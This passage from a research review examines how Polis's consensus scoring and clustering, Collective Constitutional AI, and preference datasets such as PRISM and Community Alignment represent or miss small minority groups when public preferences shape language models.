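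The number of groups also changes the score directly. A statement with 80% support in every group scores 0.64 when there are two groups and 0.33 when there are five. In more than a third of the conversations that Gelauff rechecked, the recalculated number of groups differed from the reported one, so many consensus scores would have differed too. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

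Polis's consensus score can block a statement that a minority opposes, but it can't promote one that only the minority supports. Polis also lists the statements that distinguish each group from the others. This list shows what a minority wants only if the clustering recognises that minority as a separate group instead of absorbing it into a larger one.

### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used this score to decide which public opinions would shape a language model. The process builds on Constitutional AI, a training method that uses a written list of principles to determine which of two answers is preferable.

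The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults roughly representative of the country by age, gender, income and region. Recruits had to have some familiarity with generative AI. The participants submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed or merged about three quarters of the statements, which left 275. They rejected duplicates, nonsense and hateful statements, along with those they considered irrelevant, such as a request that the AI report illegal activity.

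Polis found two opinion groups, with published sizes of 708 and 386. These add up to 92 more than the number of participants. By those figures, the smaller group has 35% of the people, barely enough to meet the Droop quota for two groups.

The researchers ranked the statements by consensus score and took them from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose 95 to match the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, so that the two documents would be comparable. They therefore didn't base the cut-off on how much support a principle needs. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, above the median of 0.70, so more than half of the 275 statements fell short. After the researchers merged similar ideas, the public constitution contained 75 principles, according to Anthropic (2023).

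With two groups, a statement could qualify if 85% of each agreed. If one group was unanimous, about 72% of the other still had to agree. A statement that only one group supported could not qualify, even if that group was larger. This requirement is much stricter than a simple majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

A minority inside one of the groups had less protection, and its influence depended on which group it was in. Suppose 10% of participants, about 109 people, opposed a statement that everyone else supported. If they were all in the smaller group, the score would be 0.717 and they would narrowly block the statement. If they were all in the larger group, the score would be 0.845 and the statement would become a principle.

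Statements below the cut-off had no influence on training. Huang and colleagues mention that they could instead have kept every statement and used the more widely supported ones more often. Minority principles would then have had some effect, but the model would also have had to deal with principles that contradict each other. The researchers already left such conflicts to the model, and they say people need more say in resolving them.

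Huang and colleagues report that opinions were not very polarised. Their index is 1 minus the difference between the shares of people who agree and disagree, so it is 1 for an even split and 0 for unanimity. The median was 0.25. But if 10% of people oppose everyone else on a statement, the index is only 0.2. A low median therefore doesn't rule out a united minority that dissents on many statements.

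The trained model scored lower for social bias than a model trained on Anthropic's constitution in all nine categories tested. It was about as capable, but its answers matched the opinions of every US political group less closely, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model declining to give opinions more often. The tests didn't compare how well the model served the two opinion groups, and the researchers chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly for privacy. The experiment shows that a developer can turn public votes into training principles, but not that small groups had a fair influence on those principles.

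### Fairer maps and summaries without clusters

Grossi proposes research into fairer versions of PCA and k-means. A fair version of PCA would lose as little information as possible while guaranteeing that the resulting map represents participants fairly, and fair clustering algorithms would replace k-means. Grossi also notes that PCA was not designed for data with only a few possible values, such as votes. Grossi doesn't specify what a fair map would have to guarantee or test one on real votes.

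A platform can also summarise a debate without sorting people into groups, by choosing a short list of statements that represents the participants. Grossi describes two ways to score such a list. The first gives each person 1 point for the first statement they support, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on. The second counts how many people support at least one statement on the list.

Suppose the list has room for five statements, and a majority and a minority each support only their own. Under the first score, a fifth majority statement adds one fifth of a point per majority member, while a first minority statement adds a full point per minority member. The minority therefore gets a place if it makes up more than a sixth of the people, which is the Droop quota for five places. Under the second score, even a minority of one gets a place, because all majority members count once the list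 includes one of their statements. If there were more than five separate groups, this score would give the places to the five largest.

In a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample, Venkat (2024), in *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, asked participants to judge how well different summaries represented their concerns. The summaries came from Polis's clustering method, an algorithm based on social choice theory, and an algorithm that tries to avoid statements that contradict each other. The social choice summary consistently did better than Polis's.

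This is the most direct evidence here that replacing clusters can make people feel better represented. It doesn't show that small minorities gained, because a summary can get better ratings overall and still leave out the views of a 2% group. Venkat cautions that the social choice method needs more theoretical work before platforms can use it.

### How Polis and its developers have responded

The developers acknowledge some of these problems. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes k-means as "very limited in the kinds of patterns it can find", but defends it as predictable and easy to interpret. The developers are testing other algorithms for analyzing conversations after they end, but say they are unlikely to add one to the live system without carefully considering the trade-offs. They also want to develop a framework for comparing clustering methods. A useful test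 for that framework would be to plant a small group in realistic voting data and check whether each method finds it.

Other critics question whether Polis's results are consensus at all. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, reports that a Dutch civic association stopped using Polis after one trial because the association's leader saw no meaningful connection between the statements Polis had identified as consensus. Connor argues that people reach consensus through discussion, and that finding a pattern in separate votes creates only an illusion of it. Polis's developers did not reply to Connor.

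By August 2026, the related platforms Agora and Finland's Voxit had stopped using Polis's own engine, according to Gelauff. They now compute opinion groups with Red Dwarf, a separate program that reimplements Polis's method, so the change may not help small groups. Agora also lets participants choose which statements to vote on, which removes the routing step that can hide unpopular statements.

Polis is adding language models. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) explored the idea, and seminar slides by Wright describe Polis 2.0, in which a language model writes reports on a conversation as it happens. Later versions are meant to recommend which statements moderators should accept. Automatic reports would save organisers a lot of work, but *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations* warns that language models' summaries of large debates can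 underrepresent minority views. A group that appears in the votes, the map and the clusters could then still be missing from the report that officials read.

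## What surveys and preference datasets show about real groups

Polis always returns at least two groups, so its results can't show whether a population contains distinct groups. Clustering software returns groups whichever of three patterns people's preferences follow. The preferences might form separate clusters, with few people in between. They might vary continuously, so that any boundary separates some people who hardly differ. Or they might cut across one another, so that people who agree about religion disagree about how friendly a chatbot should be.

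We can't distinguish these cases by how well the clusters fit, because k-means can fit well even when there are no groups. If answers to a question follow a single normal curve, two centres account for 64% of the variance and eight account for 97%. Gaps between clusters, or the same clusters reappearing in a new sample, would be better evidence of real groups.

### What 1,500 people want from a chatbot

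Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) linked people's ratings of chatbot answers to detailed profiles of the raters in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, including samples of about 300 each in the UK and US that roughly matched the census. Participants said how they wanted chatbots to behave and then held about six conversations each: two on any topic, two on their values and two on something controversial. They rated answers from 21 language models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

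Most participants agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter, giving them average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed about value alignment, whose importance scores were almost normally distributed, with a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. If k-means with $k=2$ were applied to a normal distribution with that mean and spread, it would put the cluster centres at about 33 and 75. The boundary would fall at 54, the most common score, so people who answered 53 and 55 would end up in different clusters.

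No single model suited most people. When US participants saw the most popular model alongside three others, they preferred it only 45% of the time. Rankings also varied by region. One model ranked seven places higher in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people give noisy rankings.

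*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyses what the same 1,500 people wrote when asked to instruct an imaginary AI. The table shows how many people mentioned each of several values.

| Value | Wanted it | Mixed | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Friendliness and support | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Humanlike behaviour | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails | 106 | 18 | 38 |
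| Influencing users' opinions | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of people requested, but they meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted all sides of a question, and some wanted unpopular claims that they thought "political correctness" suppressed. Grouping people because they all value truthfulness could therefore put people who want opposite answers in the same cluster.

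The 76 people who rejected humanlike behaviour are 5% of the sample, and the 38 who rejected guardrails are 2.5%. The members of each minority agree on one issue, but they form a group with a shared reward only if they also agree on others. If the two views were unrelated, only about two people would hold both. The counts probably understate both minorities, because answers averaged 40 words and people may not have mentioned everything they cared about. Two human coders also agreed only moderately on which values an answer expressed.

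### A single peak in five countries

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured more directly how preferences are distributed. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four answers to each. Three of the answers were written to differ in values, with one at each end of a dimension and one balanced between them. The fourth was a language model's default answer.

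The main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values. Averaging each person's choices gave a score between 0 and 1 on each dimension. In every country, many people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values, but the overall distribution had a single peak near "balanced".

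This is evidence against large, widely separated camps on these two dimensions. It is weaker evidence against moderately separated ones, because each score averages only about seven choices. If those choices are noisy, the scores have a standard error of up to about 0.15, and two equal camps less than 0.3 apart would appear as a single peak. Averaging also makes people who choose traditional answers on some topics and secular ones on others look the same as people who always choose the balanced answer.

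A single peak is even less informative about small groups. If a 2% group and everyone else both follow normal curves with the same spread, the group produces a second peak only when the two averages are nearly four standard deviations apart. At three standard deviations, the combined curve still has one peak, even though the group's average member is more extreme than 99.7% of the majority members on the same side of the majority's average.

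The same study found that ordinary preference datasets may miss real disagreement because people can't choose an answer they aren't offered. When 21 language models answered the prompts in English, their answers matched 41% of people's preferences. Sets of four sampled answers included a traditional one 15% of the time. Asking one model to write four answers with diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

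Zhang and colleagues tested whether this affects training. They had an automated judge label which of PRISM's original answers better reflected a given value, then fine-tuned models on those labels. The fine-tuned models beat models without this training at a rate close to chance. Models fine-tuned on deliberately varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the time.

They then used varied answers to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median person made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, so a 2% group would supply about 4,800 comparisons, against 570 in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which makes it easier to compare raters directly. Having more comparisons per person also makes groups easier to identify, but nobody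 has yet used the dataset to settle whether small groups exist.

### How little demographic labels predict

Average preferences differ between demographic groups. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, asked 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 language models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons over 55. But many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a shift of a few places can reflect a very small difference in preference.

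Average differences like these predict individual preferences poorly. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's exploratory regressions, men were about 12 percentage points less likely than women to ask for friendliness and support. Since 23% of all participants asked for it, that means roughly 17% of men and 29% of women did. Most people of either gender didn't ask, and gender accounts for only about 2% of the variance.

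In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured how much different kinds of information help a language model predict a person's ratings. Demographics generally gave a small and statistically insignificant improvement, except in a survey of Americans' opinions, where political affiliation improved predictions a lot. Examples of the person's earlier ratings helped significantly in all four large datasets.

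How well demographics explain disagreement also depends on the type of question. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, reports that demographics don't consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks such as judging word similarity. It also cites evidence that moral values matter more than geographic or cultural background when people judge offensiveness. A developer who trains one reward model per demographic group may therefore combine people who disagree and separate people who agree.

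Labels are still useful for checking a finished model. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, one that prefers an option 80% of the time and one that prefers it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the population's 50/50 split, but it misrepresents both groups.

### Whose feedback, and how developers combine it

Ali and colleagues tested how the choice of raters and the treatment of their ratings affect a trained model. Their raters judged 1,761 answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Men's toxicity ratings were 18% lower than women's. Ratings for emotional awareness were about 27% higher among conservatives than among liberals, and 44% higher among Black participants than among White participants. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe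 the odds of a higher rating rather than points on the scale.

The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on different versions of the ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the results, after agreeing with human experts on 85% of test cases. Training on equal amounts of feedback from different groups had small effects:

- Liberal feedback raised emotional awareness by 0.049 compared with conservative feedback.
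- White participants' feedback raised it by 0.046 compared with Black participants' feedback.
- Women's feedback lowered toxicity by 0.035 compared with men's.

A lower score doesn't mean that a model serves its raters worse. Conservative and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the original answers than other participants did, so they might also rate the new ones differently than GPT-4o-mini did.

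The treatment of disagreement made a larger difference.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater per answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Some of the gap is due to the amount of data, since raters agreed fully on only about one answer in seven. But averaging did much better than using a single rater, even though both leave one rating per answer.

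These results don't show that keeping disagreement preserves minority values. Averaging performed almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it discards who dissented. A simpler explanation is that the average of three ratings is a less noisy measure of toxicity than a single rating. The outcome was also a single score where lower is better, whereas a test of representation would measure how well each group's preferences were preserved.

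The rating format had a moderate effect. A five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, a three-point scale by 0.225 and a yes-or-no scale by 0.198. When the researchers trained for toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers, cut toxicity by 0.159. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, cut it by 0.020. So a developer's technical choices can change a model's behaviour more than changing the raters' demographics does.

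### Clustering real raters

Studies that cluster real people show that the results depend heavily on the choice of $k$. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) groups people by which texts they label as sexist. For 348 raters of English texts, three clusters gave the highest silhouette score, 0.43. The clusters held 75, 224 and 49 people, who labelled 22%, 44% and 64% of texts as sexist, respectively.

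For Spanish raters, the silhouette score favoured two clusters, at 0.465 against about 0.355 for three. But one of the two contained people who labelled anywhere from 7% to 89% of texts as sexist, so the researchers sensibly chose three. Neither score shows that separate groups exist, because even points spread evenly along a line have a score of 0.63 when cut in half. The English clusters also fall in order along one scale, from people who rarely see sexism to people who often do, as slices of a continuum would.

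*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) sets the number of clusters, $k$, to the smallest number of labels on any item, to try to represent every item in at least one cluster. This number doesn't depend on people's views, so a project that pays for three labels per text gets three clusters even if its raters hold two positions or ten.

Small clusters can contain distinctive views. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) used k-means to sort crowdworkers into five groups by how they would judge a job-matching system. The two largest groups had no particular preference among measures of fairness. The other three, of 41, 29 and 22 people, had such preferences and differed from one another on other measures of performance. With fewer clusters, some of these preferences could have disappeared into a larger group's average. But 22 people from one sample are too few to show that the smallest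 group would appear in another sample.

*Voices in a Crowd* (2024) partly addresses this by clustering people on their labelling behaviour alone, then checking whether the clusters match background information about them. A match makes a cluster easier to interpret, but a minority that shares no recorded characteristic would fail the check.

The best evidence that clusters carry over to new people comes from Sorensen and colleagues, who formed clusters using half of the raters and tested them on the other half. For toxicity ratings and the US opinion survey, two clusters preserved 60% and 51% of the usable information about raters, and eight clusters did about as well as individual profiles. Clustering worked less well for hate speech and moral judgements, but still preserved at least 20%. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate a failure of their method from variation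 that is harder to categorise.

Those tests measure average prediction accuracy, so predictions for a small cluster could be poor without changing the result much. The toxicity dataset has 160 raters, so a 2% group would be about three people. Studies in which the same small group reappears in a new sample or on a new topic are harder to find.

There is better evidence that individuals' general wishes persist. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years, and 92% agreed that their original instructions to an AI still reflected their preferences. Judgements of particular answers were less stable. When participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, their top-rated conversation was also their top-ranked one only 69% of the time.

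The participants also compared a model trained on everyone's PRISM data with one that adapted to each person's earlier ratings. After seeing one answer from each of four models, they chose the personalised model 31.8% of the time and the pooled one 28.5%. The difference in later ratings was 1.5 points out of 100. Perhaps people mostly want the same things from these models, or perhaps PRISM has too little data per person to learn how they differ. A small average gain could also hide a large gain for a few people with unusual preferences.

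### Who is missing

These datasets leave out many people. PRISM includes only English speakers and skews White, Western and educated. Petrova and colleagues covered two countries. Ali and colleagues also covered two, and their sample had too few conservatives, older adults and gender minorities. Community Alignment includes speakers of more languages, but in only five countries. Even where a sample matches the census, a group that makes up 2% of the population would have about six members in PRISM's US sample of 300.

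The PRISM researchers simulated what happens when an unrepresentative panel chooses one model for everyone. In the US data, panels of 100 White participants tended to choose models that the whole population liked better than those chosen by representative panels, but non-White participants were worse off. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-White panels.

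Fairness rules for clustering can't protect a group that is missing from the data, because they apply only to the people the data includes. A developer can give underrepresented raters extra weight, but if a group has no raters, neither reweighting nor adding clusters will capture its preferences.

### Useful summaries or arbitrary slices

Clustering is practical because a few clusters can predict new people's ratings nearly as well as individual profiles can. Clusters also need less data per person and don't require storing a detailed profile of each user's values. On political questions, a few broad positions explain much of the disagreement.

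There are three reasons to doubt that the clusters are real groups. Zhang and colleagues' survey found a single peak, analysts choose the number of clusters, and people seem to share preferences in different combinations. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) proposes 21 categories of reasons for preferring one answer to another. When 50 people explained choices that others had made, they needed a reason outside the list only 8% of the time, and the same categories were useful in every topic. This suggests common dimensions rather than separate camps, although a rare group's reasons could be in the remaining 8%. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) modeled each person as a combination of several shared "personas" and predicted preferences better than the methods it was compared with, especially when the situation changed.

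On balance, the evidence favours continuous, overlapping variation for most preferences, with politics as a partial exception. Clustering can succeed even without separate groups. Sorensen and colleagues found that two clusters captured over half of the information and eight captured nearly all of it, which resembles what k-means achieves on a normal curve with no groups. The comparison is rough because the two measures aren't identical. A developer could test for separate groups properly by generating artificial data with the same averages and correlations as the real data but no groups, and checking whether the real data cluster any better.

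Proportional fairness lets a quota of people claim a centre whether or not a gap separates them from everyone else. But when preferences vary continuously, the badly served people may not be a recognisable community. On PRISM's value-alignment question, with centres at 33 and 75, someone who answered 5 would be 28 points from the nearest centre. Other people at that end of the scale would be similarly far from it, but they may agree on nothing else.
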